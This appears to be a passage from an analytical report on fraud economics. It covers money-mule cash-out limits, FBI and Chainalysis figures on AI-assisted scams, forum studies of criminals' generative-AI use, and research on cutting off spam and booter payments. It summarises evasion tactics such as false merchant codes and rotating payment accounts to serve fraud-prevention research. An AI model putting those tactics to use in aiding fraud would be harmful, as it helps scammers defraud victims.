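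A better message can also change the result by persuading a larger share of people to pay. With payment costs at 40%, the operator needs 0.15% of people to pay, up from 0.1%, to keep as much as before. It is uncertain whether better writing can achieve that. At the German university, personalised emails got more than twice as many clicks as generic ones, but the researchers did not measure payments. Because payment costs are a percentage of income, they also take a share of any extra income from better messages.

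Payment costs can also affect whom a scammer pursues, because they reduce G. Raising them from 10% to 40% cuts what the scammer keeps from each victim by a third. In the million-person example with 20-cent conversations, this raises the slope at the stopping point from 1 to 1.5. The scammer gives up on the least promising targets and has about 53,000 fewer fruitless conversations, and profit falls by about 41%.

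### When cash-out sets the limit

Some operators can already steal more than they can move, so more persuasive messages would not raise their profits. *Phishing and Money Mules* (Florêncio and Herley, 2010) makes this argument about stolen bank passwords in the United States, where banks must refund customers for unauthorized transfers. Banks protect themselves by making sure they can reverse any transfer that needs only a password. A thief therefore sends the money to a mule, who forwards it in a way that nobody can reverse, such as a wire transfer abroad.

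*Is Everything We Know About Password-Stealing Wrong?* (Florêncio and Herley, 2011) describes a transfer of $9,000 from a victim's account. The mule keeps $900 as commission and sends $8,100 to the thief. When the victim notices, the bank refunds the $9,000 and takes it back from the mule. The mule has then lost the $8,100 that the thief gained, so in effect the thief has robbed the mule. If the mule can't pay, a bank is left with the debt.

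Each mule can therefore make very few transfers, and by one journalist's account most make only one. Passwords are much easier to get. Researchers who watched a single network of infected computers for ten days found 8,310 stolen banking passwords, a rate of about 300,000 a year. Using a year's worth would have taken hundreds of thousands of mules. Cisco, a network equipment company, estimated that there were as many as 10,000 stolen passwords for each available mule.

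A hypothetical gang has 30 mules and the passwords to 1,000 accounts. Each mule can handle one transfer of $9,000, so the gang can bring in $243,000 after a 10% commission. If better phishing emails double the number of passwords, its income stays the same. Ten more mules would add $81,000. Florêncio and Herley concluded that a small fall in password theft would not reduce fraud, and by the same logic a rise would not increase it.

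Their evidence that mules are scarce is indirect. Stolen passwords sold for 5% or less of the money in the accounts, which suggests that emptying the account is the difficult part. However, they had earlier blamed low prices on cheats who sell worthless passwords, and as of 2011 they knew of no published study that had observed a completed sale.

Phishers' choice of targets is better evidence. In 2007, PayPal handled $12 billion in payments, and 40% of phishing sites targeted it. The four largest American asset managers, which looked after several trillion dollars, received less than 1% of attacks. One of them, Fidelity, had no stronger login than PayPal, but its customers rarely sent money to strangers, so a thief's transfer would have been harder to get through. PayPal's customers may also have been easier to reach by mass email.

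The limit may be looser for other frauds. Florêncio and Herley wrote about American consumers' bank passwords and did not claim that their conclusions applied elsewhere. In authorised push payment fraud, the scammer deceives the victim into making the transfer, and the bank may have less power or obligation to reverse it. If the victim can be persuaded to send cryptocurrency, the scammer may not need a mule's bank account. Generative models could also help to recruit mules, since they can cheaply write plausible job offers and answer applicants' questions. But each new mule still needs an account that the bank has no reason to distrust, and the bank will have a reason soon after the first fraudulent transfer.

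## What has happened so far to the scale and earnings of AI-assisted fraud?

Reported losses from internet crime in the United States have doubled since ChatGPT appeared in late 2022. They had been growing even faster before that, so the rise alone is weak evidence that generative models have made fraud more profitable. Victims seldom know what software a scammer used, and scammers don't disclose their earnings, so researchers have had to rely on complaints to the police, public records of cryptocurrency payments, and criminals' posts to one another on open forums.

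### Losses reported to the FBI

The FBI's *2025 IC3 Annual Report* (2026) records 1,008,597 complaints to the bureau's Internet Crime Complaint Center in 2025, most of them from the United States, with losses of $20.9 billion. The 2024 figures were 859,532 complaints and $16.6 billion, according to PYMNTS's *FBI Flags $893 Million in AI-Driven Scams*. The number of complaints rose by 17% and the average loss by about 7%, so most of the growth in total losses came from more people reporting.

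| Year | Reported losses | Change on previous year |
|---|---|---|
| 2020 | $4.2 billion | |
| 2021 | $6.9 billion | +64% |
| 2022 | $10.3 billion | +49% |
| 2023 | $12.5 billion | +21% |
| 2024 | $16.6 billion | +33% |
| 2025 | $20.9 billion | +26% |

The 2025 increase was the largest in the table in dollars, but the two years with the fastest percentage growth came before most people had used a chatbot. The totals also include crimes other than fraud, and they depend on how many victims know of the centre and report to it. They don't show what would have happened without generative models. Growth might have slowed further, for instance.

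Phishing losses reported to the FBI rose from $18.7 million in 2023 to $70 million in 2024 and $216 million in 2025, but still made up only about 1% of all losses. The rise is roughly what one would expect if better messages were deceiving more people, though a change in how staff sort complaints could also move a lot of money between categories. The FBI gives each complaint a single crime type, so a scam that starts with a phishing message may be counted as another type.

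### What counts as "AI-related"

For 2025, the FBI also published its first count of AI-related complaints. It recorded 22,364, with losses of $893 million, or about 2% of all complaints and 4% of all losses. The FBI counts a complaint as AI-related if it mentions artificial intelligence, even if no one has established that the scammer used a model.

Counting AI-assisted fraud by whether victims mention AI could produce errors in both directions. A victim who chatted for weeks with a language model without suspecting it would not mention AI, while someone who lost money to a fake fund that promised profits from an "AI trading robot" presumably would, even if a person had typed every message. Investment complaints mentioning AI account for $632 million of the more than $8 billion in investment fraud, and the FBI concludes that many victims don't realise how far AI may be involved. That may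 well be true, but the gap would look the same if most of those scams had used no AI.

Dividing losses by complaints gives a rough comparison of how much victims lost in each group.

| Type of fraud | Complaints mentioning AI | Average loss | Average loss in other complaints |
|---|---|---|---|
| Investment | 4,356 | $145,000 | $117,000 |
| Business email compromise | 135 | $224,000 | $122,000 |
| Tech support | 574 | $34,000 | $45,000 |
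| Romance and other false relationships | 626 | $30,000 | $40,000 |
| Government impersonation | 260 | $27,000 | $25,000 |

In business email compromise, a fraudster poses as an executive or supplier and asks a company to send money. The average loss is almost twice as high when the complaint mentions AI, but that average comes from only 135 complaints, and one very large theft could account for much of the difference. In romance fraud, the average loss is lower when the complaint mentions AI, although a model should save the most labour in long conversations. The romance figures include calls in which a cloned voice imitates a relative in trouble, and victims lost about $5 million to these calls in all. Many romance-baiting cases are probably counted as investment fraud instead, because the victims lost their money through supposed investments.

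The FBI's breakdown by crime type is also incomplete, covering 13,496 AI-related complaints, about 60% of the total. There is only one year of data, which is too little to show a trend. Next year's count may rise simply because more people have learned to suspect AI.

### Scams that buy AI tools

Chainalysis, a company that traces cryptocurrency payments, has evidence from public ledgers. Many scammers take payment in cryptocurrency, and the ledgers show these payments and some of what the scammers buy. *Written Testimony of Jacqueline Burns Koven* (Burns Koven, 2026), by the company's head of cyber threat intelligence, presented Chainalysis's findings to a US Senate committee in January 2026.

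Chainalysis separated scams that had sent money to known AI vendors from scams that had not. The vendors were Chinese, often did business on the messaging app Telegram, and sold face-swapping software, deepfake tools and language models.

| | Link to an AI vendor | No such link |
|---|---|---|
| Average takings per operation | $3.2 million | $719,000 |
| Median takings per day | $4,838 | $518 |
| Average transfers received per day | 35.1 | 3.89 |

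Fraud operations linked to AI vendors took in about 4.5 times as much money in total as those without such links. They received nine times as many transfers a day, and their daily takings were also about nine times as high, so the typical transfer was probably of similar size in both groups, roughly $135. This figure is approximate because it divides a median by an average. The higher daily takings seem to come from more payments, which could mean more victims or more payments from each.

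Burns Koven infers that AI lets scammers manage more victims at once. According to The Next Web's *Crypto impersonation scams grew 1,400% as AI supercharged fraud*, the need for trained staff who spoke the victim's language had limited how many people a scam network could work on, and generative tools removed that limit.

The comparison cannot establish that AI tools raise scammers' income, because large operations may be more likely to buy them. Suppose AI tools have no effect on income, large operations earn $5 million each, and small ones earn $500,000. If 60% of the operations that buy AI tools are large, but only 5% of the others are, the buyers average $3.2 million and the others $725,000. These invented figures almost exactly reproduce the gap that Chainalysis found.

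The same testimony contains a strong hint of something like this. Scams that bought phishing kits, which are packages of ready-made fake websites, were 688 times as effective in dollar terms as regular scams, and those that bought social media accounts in bulk were 238 times as effective. Such tools are useful, but it is hard to believe that they multiply a scammer's income several hundred times. Buying from specialists is more likely to be a mark of a large, professional operation. The multiple for AI vendors is by far the smallest of the three.

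A scam's size could also affect whether analysts can link it to a vendor. Larger operations use more wallets and leave more traces, which gives Chainalysis more chances to spot a payment for AI tools.

The comparison probably also understates any income gain from AI, because Chainalysis can't see when scammers pay for AI by card or use a free chatbot. The romance-baiting insiders whom Gressel and colleagues interviewed from late 2024 onward all described using ChatGPT daily, so many scams in the "no link" group probably used AI too. The comparison is between scams that bought specialised tools from these vendors and all other scams.

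Comparing each operation's takings before and after its first payment to an AI vendor would be more informative. Chainalysis should be able to do this because the ledgers record dates, although a scam might buy tools just when it was expanding for other reasons. The company also has a commercial interest in the answer because it sells AI-based fraud detection, and it urged Congress to promote such technology.

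### How much cryptocurrency scammers took in 2025

The total most often quoted from this work, $17 billion for 2025, is a projection. By January 2026 Chainalysis had recorded at least $14 billion and expected the figure to pass $17 billion as it identified more scammers' wallets. Chainalysis' *The 2025 Crypto Crime Report* (2025) states that its estimate of all illicit activity in a given year had grown by an average of 25% by the next annual report. Adding 25% to $14 billion gives $17.5 billion.

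These revisions make it hard to say how fast scams are growing. According to PYMNTS's *Chainalysis Says AI Scams Drove Crypto Fraud up 17% in 2025*, Chainalysis first put the 2024 total at $9.9 billion and later raised it to $12 billion. The headline's 17% is the rise from $12 billion to the $14 billion recorded so far for 2025, which compares a revised estimate with an early one. Comparing the first estimates for each year gives 41%, while Fortune (2026) reported growth of about 30%.

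Despite the headline, none of these rates isolates the contribution of AI. 2025 was a record year, but by Chainalysis's count scammers had already received more than $12 billion in each of the previous five years. Impersonation scams grew by 1,400%, and the best-known example, a wave of text messages about unpaid road tolls, used a kit called Lighthouse. Burns Koven describes the kit as having hundreds of website templates, which criminals used to create about 200,000 fraudulent sites in 20 days, so fraud can evidently grow very quickly with templates alone.

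The FBI counts the losses that victims report, whereas tracing companies count what they can prove from cryptocurrency ledgers, according to a Thomson Reuters article. In 2025 the FBI received reports of $11.4 billion in losses involving cryptocurrency, mostly from one country. That is about four-fifths of the $14 billion that Chainalysis had recorded for scams worldwide. Some of the FBI's total concerns other crimes, and victims may overstate their losses, but the two figures are close enough to suggest that Chainalysis was still missing a good deal.

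Since about 2022, ledgers have recorded a noticeable drop in payments to romance-baiting scams during the week of Chinese New Year, after adjustment for trend and season. Burns Koven uses this to show that the people behind the scams are in East and Southeast Asia. The drop also suggests that the scams' income still depends on people being at work. A scam run mainly by software could continue through the holiday, unless it relied on closers or launderers who took the week off.

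### What criminals tell one another

*Stand-Alone Complex or Vibercrime?* (Hughes, Collier and Thomas, 2026) is the largest study so far of how offenders talk about generative AI. It uses CrimeBB, the Cambridge Cybercrime Centre's collection of more than 100 million posts from underground forums and chat channels, going back more than 15 years. The forums cover general hacking and specialities such as stolen accounts, search spam, video game cheating and romance scams.

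The researchers searched for words such as "GPT", "Claude" and "vibe coding" (having a model write software from plain-language requests, with little attention to the code). After dropping threads that began before November 2022, they had 97,895 threads up to December 2025. Software grouped these by subject, and two researchers closely read 3,203 of them: 300 chosen at random, 300 from across the subject groups, and 2,603 that a language model had identified as being about AI-assisted coding. One of the two then read more than 20,000 other threads.

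Random samples showed that AI coding was a small part of the underground conversation and that other uses were much more common. In the threads that the language model had picked, AI coding had seemed to dominate. A search for dramatic examples of AI in cybercrime will find some, but they are not typical.

Hughes and colleagues set out two extremes in advance. In one, a single offender buys a "crime gang in a box", a set of AI agents that does the work of a group. In the other, chatbots save some time and let in some newcomers but leave the business unchanged. Their findings were closer to the second, with fewer newcomers than it assumes.

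Beginners got little out of AI coding tools. They already had free or cheap scripts that other people had written and tested, and without some knowledge of programming they couldn't tell what was wrong with a model's code. Experienced users did save time, mostly on ordinary programming tasks where they would once have searched the web. WormGPT and similar "dark" chatbots, which sellers advertised as free of restrictions, caused much excitement, but hardly anyone described achieving anything with them. The people behind one such product eventually admitted that it was "nothing more than an unrestricted ChatGPT". The researchers also found no market for AI services that handle servers or cash-out.

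Adoption was greatest in businesses that were already automated and earned very little per item, mainly search spam, social media bots and the cheaper kinds of romance fraud. Search spammers build websites, push them up Google's rankings and collect advertising money. They used models to fill these sites with text, but still did a lot of manual work to keep Google from lowering the pages' rankings. Others had ChatGPT write e-books and pasted the chapters together by hand. Such schemes often brought in only a few hundred dollars a week.

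### Complaints of falling income

From 2024 onward, many search spammers reported declining revenue. They blamed Google's AI summaries, which answer a question before the reader reaches any website, and the growing number of people who ask a chatbot instead of searching. They usually responded by using models to produce even more pages, which makes each page worth less. Some began trying to get chatbots to recommend their products, for example by planting mentions on Reddit. One user claimed to own more than 30% of the sources ChatGPT cited on one topic, but said this had not yet brought in any visitors.

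Something similar happened in "eWhoring", the forums' name for earning money from sexual chats under a false identity. Offenders used recorded videos and prepared scripts long before they could use generative models. By 2025, forum users were complaining that customers expected to be talking to a bot, that other sellers had flooded the market, and that some men had turned to AI companions instead. One piece of advice on the forums was to go back to real conversation, advertise it as such, and charge more.

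A few people did better. One seller described answering customers in a cloned voice in real time, producing photographs on request as proof of identity, and occasionally making live deepfake video calls. He had started with simpler deepfakes and bought better equipment as money came in. Such work looks closer to the costly, high-value end of the trade than to mass automation.

Herley and Florêncio's fishing model would predict most of these complaints, because in it newcomers keep arriving until the average scammer earns no more than he could elsewhere. Generative AI can also shrink the pool of customers directly, by giving them another way to get what they wanted, an effect that appears on the forums but not in the model.

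Complaints are imperfect evidence of income because, as one forum user pointed out, someone who has found a profitable method has good reason to keep quiet about it. Hughes and colleagues reply that these communities normally turn successful methods into guides and tools for sale, so they would have expected to see such a market if the gains were large.

### After January 2026

Coding models improved markedly around the start of 2026, so the researchers took another sample that ran to 10 July and read 575 threads from it. Programming with Claude had become widespread on the forums, much as it had in the legitimate software industry. Newcomers still complained that they could not get working results, and people who had built software quickly struggled to maintain it.

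Wider use had not made the forum members noticeably richer. Many reported falling prices for software services and a shortage of freelance work. In a common type of thread, someone announced a finished AI-assisted project and then complained that it earned nothing. In a typical discussion of personal finances, people mentioned doing low-paid manual jobs to supplement their income from fraud. Scammers had also begun selling other forum members fake access to Claude.

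Agents (models that carry out a series of steps without supervision) mostly did dull administrative work and ran bots. Users talked more about phone farms, which are racks of real mobile phones that make automated accounts look like separate people. They also bought more access to home internet connections to disguise where their traffic came from. These distribution costs seem to have become more important as content became cheaper.

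The sample ends before the newest models. If criminals get models that can break into computer networks without human help, the finding that beginners gain little may no longer hold. That would matter most for hacking. Search spammers and romance scammers already had enough technical skill, and a more capable model would not reduce the number of people competing for the same clicks.

### What open forums leave out

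The forums in CrimeBB are open to anyone, so Hughes and colleagues could not observe invitation-only groups, larger organisations or people who communicate only in private. They note that some activity may have moved to Telegram and Discord. They saw plenty of interest in using deepfakes to defraud companies but hardly any first-hand accounts of doing so. They suspect that more professional groups carry out such fraud, whatever its extent.

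This weakens their argument that real gains would have produced a market for tools. The Telegram vendors that Burns Koven describes are such a market, but their customers are not the people who post on open forums. Scam operations pay for these products, which suggests that they expect some benefit but doesn't show how much they gain.

AI developers' reports on the accounts they close, such as OpenAI's on the fake dating agency, describe how some of these groups work. These reports are good evidence that a kind of misuse happens, but not of how often, because each developer sees only its own users and chooses which cases to publish. They also don't show how well a group would have done without the model.

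Case reports from security companies warrant extra caution because, as Hughes and colleagues observe, these companies have an incentive to present a small experiment as a major development.

### Intensification or step change

The evidence has two plausible readings. One is that generative models have intensified existing criminal trades, with offenders producing more and competing harder but not earning much more on average. The other is that this is true of amateurs, but professional groups have sharply increased their scale and earnings because models removed the staffing limit on profitable long scams.

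| Observation | Old trades, intensified | Step change for professional groups |
|---|---|---|
| Forum users report falling income | Cheap content has crowded their markets | Better-equipped groups may be taking their victims |
| Scams that pay AI vendors take in 4.5 times as much | Large scams buy more of everything | Each worker can now handle more victims |
| US losses have doubled since 2022 | They were growing faster before | Automation may have kept growth from slowing |
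| Romance-baiting income dips at Chinese New Year | The scams still need their workers | Hard to explain, unless closers or launderers are the limit |
| Insiders called models dearer than trafficked labour | Models assist workers without replacing them | True up to 2025, but prices may since have changed |

The first reading fits the evidence up to mid-2026 better and needs fewer assumptions. The evidence supports it well for the small operators who post on forums. For the large romance-baiting groups, which probably take much more money, the evidence consists of interviews that ended in 2025, a comparison that cannot separate cause from size, and a handful of published cases. A step change there could have begun without yet appearing in these sources.

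If it has, it should appear in the ledgers before it appears in victims' complaints. The holiday dip would shrink as software took over conversations that workers used to have. Individual operations, including small ones that had bought few other supplies, would also start to take in more money soon after their first payment to an AI vendor.

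## What did research on spam and other online crime find about cutting off income?

Researchers found that spam businesses could replace a website within minutes but needed days or weeks to replace a bank account. They also found that a persistent campaign against those accounts could shut down most of a trade. The findings are relevant to operators who use generative models because spam was almost as cheap to produce as AI-written messages are now.

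The evidence comes from two trades. Between 2010 and 2012, researchers studied shops that used spam to sell medicines, fake watches and pirated software. Since 2014, police forces and payment companies have tried to disrupt websites that sell attacks on other websites.

### How a card payment works

A card payment involves five parties: the cardholder, the issuing bank that provided the card, the card network (usually Visa or Mastercard), the acquiring bank and the merchant. *Priceless* (McCoy, Dharmdasani and colleagues, 2012) explains how a payment is processed. The cardholder types a card number into the merchant's payment page, and the merchant sends it with the price to its acquiring bank. That bank uses the card network to ask the issuing bank for approval. The issuing bank considers details such as the amount, the country and a code for the merchant's line of business. If it approves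 the payment, it sets the money aside and sends it to the acquiring bank, usually within about a day.

A cardholder can dispute a charge for months after the purchase. If the seller has disappeared by then, the acquiring bank has to cover the refund. Banks therefore class some trades, such as online pharmacies and pornography, as high-risk, and many won't serve them at all. The others charge them higher fees. An ordinary shop might pay less than 2% of each sale, while a high-risk seller might pay 10% or more, plus up to $2 per transaction.

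The bank also protects itself by keeping back part of the seller's revenue, typically 10% for 90 to 180 days. This is called a holdback. After six months, the bank holds about $600,000 from a seller that takes $1 million a month on 180-day terms. If the bank closes the account because of a complaint about criminal activity, the seller can lose all of it.

Card networks can fine an acquiring bank for serving illegal businesses, raise the fine after each further violation, and ultimately bar the bank from offering merchant accounts. According to Chase's *Payment Brand Protection Programs* (2022), a leaflet for sellers, the bank charges the seller for any fine and almost always closes the account immediately. The seller may also be added to MATCH, a Mastercard list that payment companies check before they accept a new customer. These rules can hurt honest firms too, since Chase may close the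 account of a seller that took part unwittingly, and it doesn't tell the seller what illegal activity the network found.

### Tracing spam to its banks

In *Interview with Stefan Savage* (;login:, 2011), Savage, a computer scientist at the University of California, San Diego, recalled reading a history of the war on drugs. It described how attempts to cut supply had failed because the authorities understood the economics of distribution poorly. Savage and his colleagues thought security researchers understood online crime no better, and set out to map the whole spam business.

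*Click Trajectories* (2011), by Levchenko, Pitsillidis and colleagues, covers spam advertising medicines, replica luxury goods and counterfeit software. From August to October 2010, the team collected nearly a billion web links from spam emails, some from anti-spam companies and others from spam-sending malware that the team ran in a controlled environment. Software visited the advertised sites, grouped pages that looked alike and matched the groups to affiliate programmes.

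The researchers had to buy from the sellers to find out which banks took the money. They needed cards whose records identified the seller's bank, and most prepaid cards didn't show it. A supermarket gift card did, but then new American rules led most issuers to stop allowing foreign payments. A member of the team cold-called card companies until one agreed to create a new card for each purchase and share the full records. Of 120 attempted purchases, 76 were authorised and 56 settled. Of those 56 orders, 49 arrived.

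The 76 authorised purchases went through only 13 acquiring banks. Levchenko and colleagues then estimated how much of the spam depended on each supplier.

| Step | How concentrated it was | What a replacement took |
|---|---|---|
| Domain names | One Russian registrar had registered almost 40% of the advertised domains | Under $1 each in bulk |
| Web hosting | The largest host had just over 10% of the web servers | From about $30 a month, with thousands of providers to choose from |
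| Goods | 13 suppliers, with no clear bottleneck | Probably easy to find |
| Card payments | Three banks served more than 95% of the advertised goods | At least five days, often weeks |

As with BogusBazaar's reliance on Cloudflare, concentration alone was a poor guide to where to intervene. More than 80% of the spam led to sites on just 100 internet addresses, but a spammer who lost a server could rent another or use a hijacked computer, and a thousand hijacked computers in Asia cost $5 to $10. Payment services were harder to replace. Few banks would knowingly accept high-risk sellers, and the researchers could not find a payment company that would open an account in less than five days.

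The 95% figure is a share of spam rather than sales, so it gives most weight to the most heavily advertised goods. It also assumes that every shop in a programme used the same bank, which was true of nearly all the test purchases. The team paid only with Visa cards and left out gambling and pornography.

The researchers kept placing orders for the next four months. Many programmes still used the same banks. The others mostly switched to banks in the original group, and only one new bank appeared. The pool of willing banks was evidently small, but sellers could move within it, so persuading a single bank to drop its spam customers would not have been enough. Around 25 January 2011, for example, three large pharmacy programmes all seem to have switched from one Azerbaijani bank to another.

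Levchenko and colleagues suggested that American issuing banks could refuse certain kinds of payment to blacklisted acquiring banks. If a seller changed banks, a few test purchases could identify the new bank faster than the seller could open another account. US banks had already blocked some online gambling payments in a similar way. The researchers expected political resistance to a blacklist, and they had no such intervention to measure at the time.

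### What happened when brand owners complained

In November 2011, brand owners began buying counterfeits of their own products from spam-advertised shops and reporting the sales to the card networks. The networks traced each payment to an acquiring bank and told the bank to deal with the seller or face fines.

McCoy and colleagues were already making regular test purchases from 40 affiliate programmes, 25 selling medicines and 15 selling software. Over two years they attempted 676 orders, and 429 succeeded. The card records showed which merchant account had received each payment, and the researchers also obtained the dates of many complaints. After a complaint, the account nearly always disappeared within 30 days. PharmCash, a pharmacy programme, lost accounts at one bank in Mauritius and one in Georgia. It opened a new account at each, lost both after a second round of complaints, and moved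 to two banks in China.

The researchers then looked at what happened to the next order after any account dropped out of use. Of these accounts, 48 disappeared after complaints and 185 without a known complaint. Accounts can also disappear because of too many chargebacks, a bank's concern about risk or a change of payment company.

| Next order | Medicines, no complaint (141) | Medicines, complaint (32) | Software, no complaint (44) | Software, complaint (16) | All, no complaint (185) | All, complaint (48) |
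|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Went through the same bank | 35% | 9% | 41% | 13% | 36% | 10% |
| Went through a different bank | 47% | 78% | 41% | 50% | 45% | 69% |
| Failed | 18% | 13% | 18% | 38% | 18% | 21% |

The clearest effect of complaints was to drive sellers away from their banks. After a complaint, only 5 of 48 sellers used another account at the same bank, compared with about a third when there was no complaint. A seller forced to move loses sales while it looks for a new bank, and probably loses the holdback too, which in many cases exceeded $1 million.

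The evidence that complaints stopped sellers from taking payments at all is much weaker. For software, the failure rate doubled after a complaint, but that was only six failures out of 16, when about three would have been expected otherwise. For medicines, the failure rate was slightly lower after a complaint than without one. Some failures may also have been unrelated to banks, because sellers had learned to recognise and refuse test buyers. The brand owners also chose which accounts to report, so the reported and unreported accounts may have differed from the start.

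Better evidence that the software campaign worked comes from the sellers. In late November 2011 the operators of one programme, OEMPay, told their promoters that the programme's bank had stopped working and that they were closing until they found another. They asked the promoters to send their visitors elsewhere. A member of a Russian-language forum wrote that "the sun is setting on the OEM era" (OEM was the trade's name for counterfeit software). A week later the same member reported that all the programmes had closed.

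That was a slight exaggeration. Two programmes kept their banks by removing the complaining company's products, and went on selling pirated copies of other firms' software. A Baltic banking crisis that same month also contributed to the disruption, because it affected one of the four banks that had served most of the software programmes.

McCoy and colleagues attribute the difference between the software and pharmacy trades mainly to how thoroughly complainants pursued sellers. One large software company went after every programme and every replacement account, so a bank that took on a software seller could expect trouble almost at once. The drug companies' complaints were less comprehensive, and the pharmacy trade was larger, more profitable and more sophisticated. Even so, pharmacy promoters were suffering by March 2012, when one wrote that Visa was "burning us with napalm".

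### What it cost sellers to adapt

Sellers found ways to stay in business, but nearly all of these reduced at least one term in the profit equation. Some sellers tried to keep out test buyers by phoning new customers or asking for identity documents. When one pharmacy programme demanded photo identification, a promoter complained that new customers had stopped buying, and another said that only about 10% of orders were going through. Other programmes served only existing customers, but an earlier study of the trade had found that repeat orders made up about 30% of sales.

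Some pharmacies replaced brand-name drugs with generic equivalents so that the brand owner had no trademark to defend, but Americans looking for Viagra might not buy "sildenafil citrate". Western Union transfers, electronic cheques and Bitcoin avoided the card networks, but software sellers who tried alternatives such as PayPal and Bitcoin had little success.

Other sellers hid what they were selling from the card networks. In 2010, about 90% of the pharmacy payments in the study carried the correct business code, but by the final two months nearly 70% carried a false one. A few sellers passed their payments through the account of an unrelated business. These arrangements kept the money coming in but were easier to shut down, because disguising a payment breaks the networks' rules whatever the product is, so a bank can close the account without a complaint from a brand owner.

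McCoy and colleagues measured whether sellers could take payments. They did not measure how much money sellers made, so their study shows that the campaigns imposed costs but not how much profits fell.

### Taking down domains, hosts and botnets

Action against websites and servers works faster, but its effect usually fades quickly. In November 2008, internet providers cut off McColo, a California hosting company whose servers controlled several large botnets (networks of hijacked computers). By most estimates at the time, worldwide spam fell by more than half almost overnight, but it had returned to roughly its old level by the following spring. The botnets' operators could rent servers elsewhere, and hijacked computers were cheap enough to build new botnets.

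McCoy and colleagues point out that domain seizures are even easier to work around, since a replacement takes only minutes. Levchenko and colleagues had earlier found that spammers very quickly got around action by registrars, the companies that sell domain names. A spammer can also put the new address in the next batch of emails, so potential customers never notice the change.

A domain matters more to a business whose customers come back to a familiar address, as one group of criminal websites discovered.

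### Cutting off payments to booter services

A booter service sells denial-of-service attacks, which flood a website or a home internet connection with traffic until it stops working. Many customers are young gamers who want to knock an opponent offline, and a month's subscription typically costs $10 to $20. Researchers can measure the effects of an intervention unusually well because they can detect many of the attacks themselves and some booters publish running totals of their attacks.

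*Stress Testing the Booters* (Karami, Park and McCoy, 2015) examined what happened when PayPal started closing booters' accounts. The researchers tracked the PayPal accounts of 23 reasonably stable booters for about six weeks in spring 2014, then reported them to PayPal, which froze them and looked for others. The average life of an account fell from about eight days to a little over three. The share of booters that could take PayPal payments on a given day fell from 70–80% to about 10%, then fluctuated between 10% and 30%. Seven of the 23 booters shut down.

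Two booters avoided long interruptions by constantly changing PayPal accounts, although the researchers kept finding and reporting the new ones. Many others also continued to open PayPal accounts despite repeatedly losing the money in them, presumably because other ways of taking payment were worth much less to them.

Leaked customer records support the same conclusion. Fewer than 2% of the people who registered with Lizard Stresser, a booter that took only Bitcoin, bought a subscription, compared with 15% and 23% at two booters that took PayPal. News coverage had probably drawn curious visitors to Lizard Stresser, so payment methods may not explain the whole gap. But 42 of its 225 support requests came from people who wanted to pay with PayPal.

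Most booters were also too small to buy better access to card payments. One earned about $2,000 a month, and a much larger one about $25,000. Spam pharmacies and sellers of fake antivirus software paid $25,000 to $50,000 up front for a dedicated merchant account, but they took in millions of dollars a month.

Karami and colleagues followed the booters for only a few weeks after the intervention. A leaked database from vDOS, one of the most successful booters, covers a longer period. *Booted*, by Brunt, Pandey and McCoy, put vDOS's income at more than $597,000 over two years. According to the study's monthly figures, reported on the journalist Brian Krebs's blog KrebsOnSecurity (2017), customers' payments peaked at over $42,000 in the month before PayPal's intervention affected vDOS in August 2015. They had fallen to just over $20,000 by the last full month of records, in mid-2016.

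| Payment method | Change in August 2015 | Later |
|---|---|---|
| PayPal | Down $12,458 (44%) | No payments by July 2016 |
| Bitcoin | Up $6,360 (71%) | The only method left by July 2016 |
| Other card processors | Not yet in use | $18,167 in September 2015, $1,700 in June 2016 |

In that first month, extra Bitcoin payments made up for only about half of the lost PayPal income. Most people who had paid through PayPal never came back. In *Undermining Cybercrime*, Pandey, Brunt and McCoy found that customers used to regulated payment methods were unlikely to switch to Bitcoin. vDOS also launched about 40% fewer attacks.

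These figures may overstate what the owners lost. They record what customers paid, and the owners may not have received all of the earlier money because PayPal had been freezing some booters' accounts before the campaign. No comparable booter kept its PayPal accounts, so some of the decline could have had other causes, such as competition. vDOS cost very little to run and probably remained profitable on Bitcoin alone. It closed only after the police arrested its two owners in September 2016.

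### Police action against booters

Police have used arrests, court cases, website seizures and warnings against booters. *Booting the Booters* (Collier, Thomas and colleagues, 2019) estimated the effects from weekly counts of attacks. The main data came from decoy servers that booters unknowingly used to carry out attacks. The researchers built a statistical model of the normal trend and seasonal pattern between June 2016 and April 2019, identified periods when attacks fell well below it, and looked for events that coincided with those periods.

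*Assessing the Aftermath* (Vu, Kristoff and colleagues, 2025) studied a larger campaign that began in December 2022. Police took down about half of the booters then operating, including the largest, and made a smaller round of seizures in May 2023.

| Event | Fall in attacks worldwide | Duration |
|---|---|---|
| HackForums, a large hacking forum, closes its booter section (October 2016) | 30% | 13 weeks |
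| Sentencing of a man linked to vDOS (December 2017) | 24% | 3 weeks |
| Seizure of Webstresser, then the largest booter (April 2018) | 21% | 3 weeks |
| Sentencing over the Mirai botnet, and other events (October 2018) | 40% | 8 weeks |
| Seizure of 15 domains and three arrests (December 2018) | 32% | 10 weeks |
| Seizure of 49 domains (December 2022) | 20–40% | About 6 weeks |
| Seizure of 13 domains (May 2023) | Little or none | – |

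Collier and colleagues looked for falls in attacks first and then for explanations, so some of the matches could be coincidences. The effects of court cases varied a lot between countries, and the researchers concluded that sentencing had no consistent effect. There is stronger evidence that the effects of broad action lasted longer than those of removing a single large booter. Closing the HackForums section took away the place where customers compared services, and the 2018 seizures removed two of the three largest booters at once.

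None of these falls lasted, although the trade became more concentrated in 2018. The one large booter that survived the seizures ended up with about 60% of a recovering market, so another strike against it would have done more damage. One booter that the police had closed returned in March under a similar name.

After the 2022 seizures, more than half of the seized booter sites returned, typically within a day. After the second round, all of them returned, typically within two days. Most of their customers did not follow. *Taking Down Booters*, the research team's own summary on Light Blue Touchpaper, reports that visits to the revived sites were 80–90% lower than before. Booter customers look for a site they know, so changing address hurts a booter more than a pharmacy that can advertise its new address in its next spam emails.

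Many of the seized booters therefore lost most of their business, while the trade as a whole recovered. Two major booters stayed open throughout, and smaller ones picked up the rest of the demand. Some operators gave up, offered their software for sale or looked for other work. The campaign looks like a complete failure if judged by how many sites returned, but a success if judged by visits to those sites. The number of attacks, a better measure of the harm, fell for about six weeks.

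One measure, which cost a few thousand pounds, targeted customers instead of suppliers. From late December 2017 to June 2018, the UK's National Crime Agency paid for Google search advertisements that warned people in Britain looking for booters that the attacks were illegal. Attacks on British targets stopped growing, while attacks on American targets grew faster than before. Growth in Britain resumed a couple of months after the advertisements ended. The comparison assumes that most attackers choose targets in their own country, which is plausible for gamers.

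### When cutting off payments works

The cost of each account closure to the seller depends on how often closures happen. A hypothetical pharmacy programme has sales of $10 million a year. Commissions, goods and fees take 70% of sales, and fixed costs are $1 million. The programme needs 14 days to replace a merchant account, and each closure costs it a 10% holdback on up to 180 days of sales. These figures are invented, apart from the holdback. Amounts in the table are in millions of dollars.

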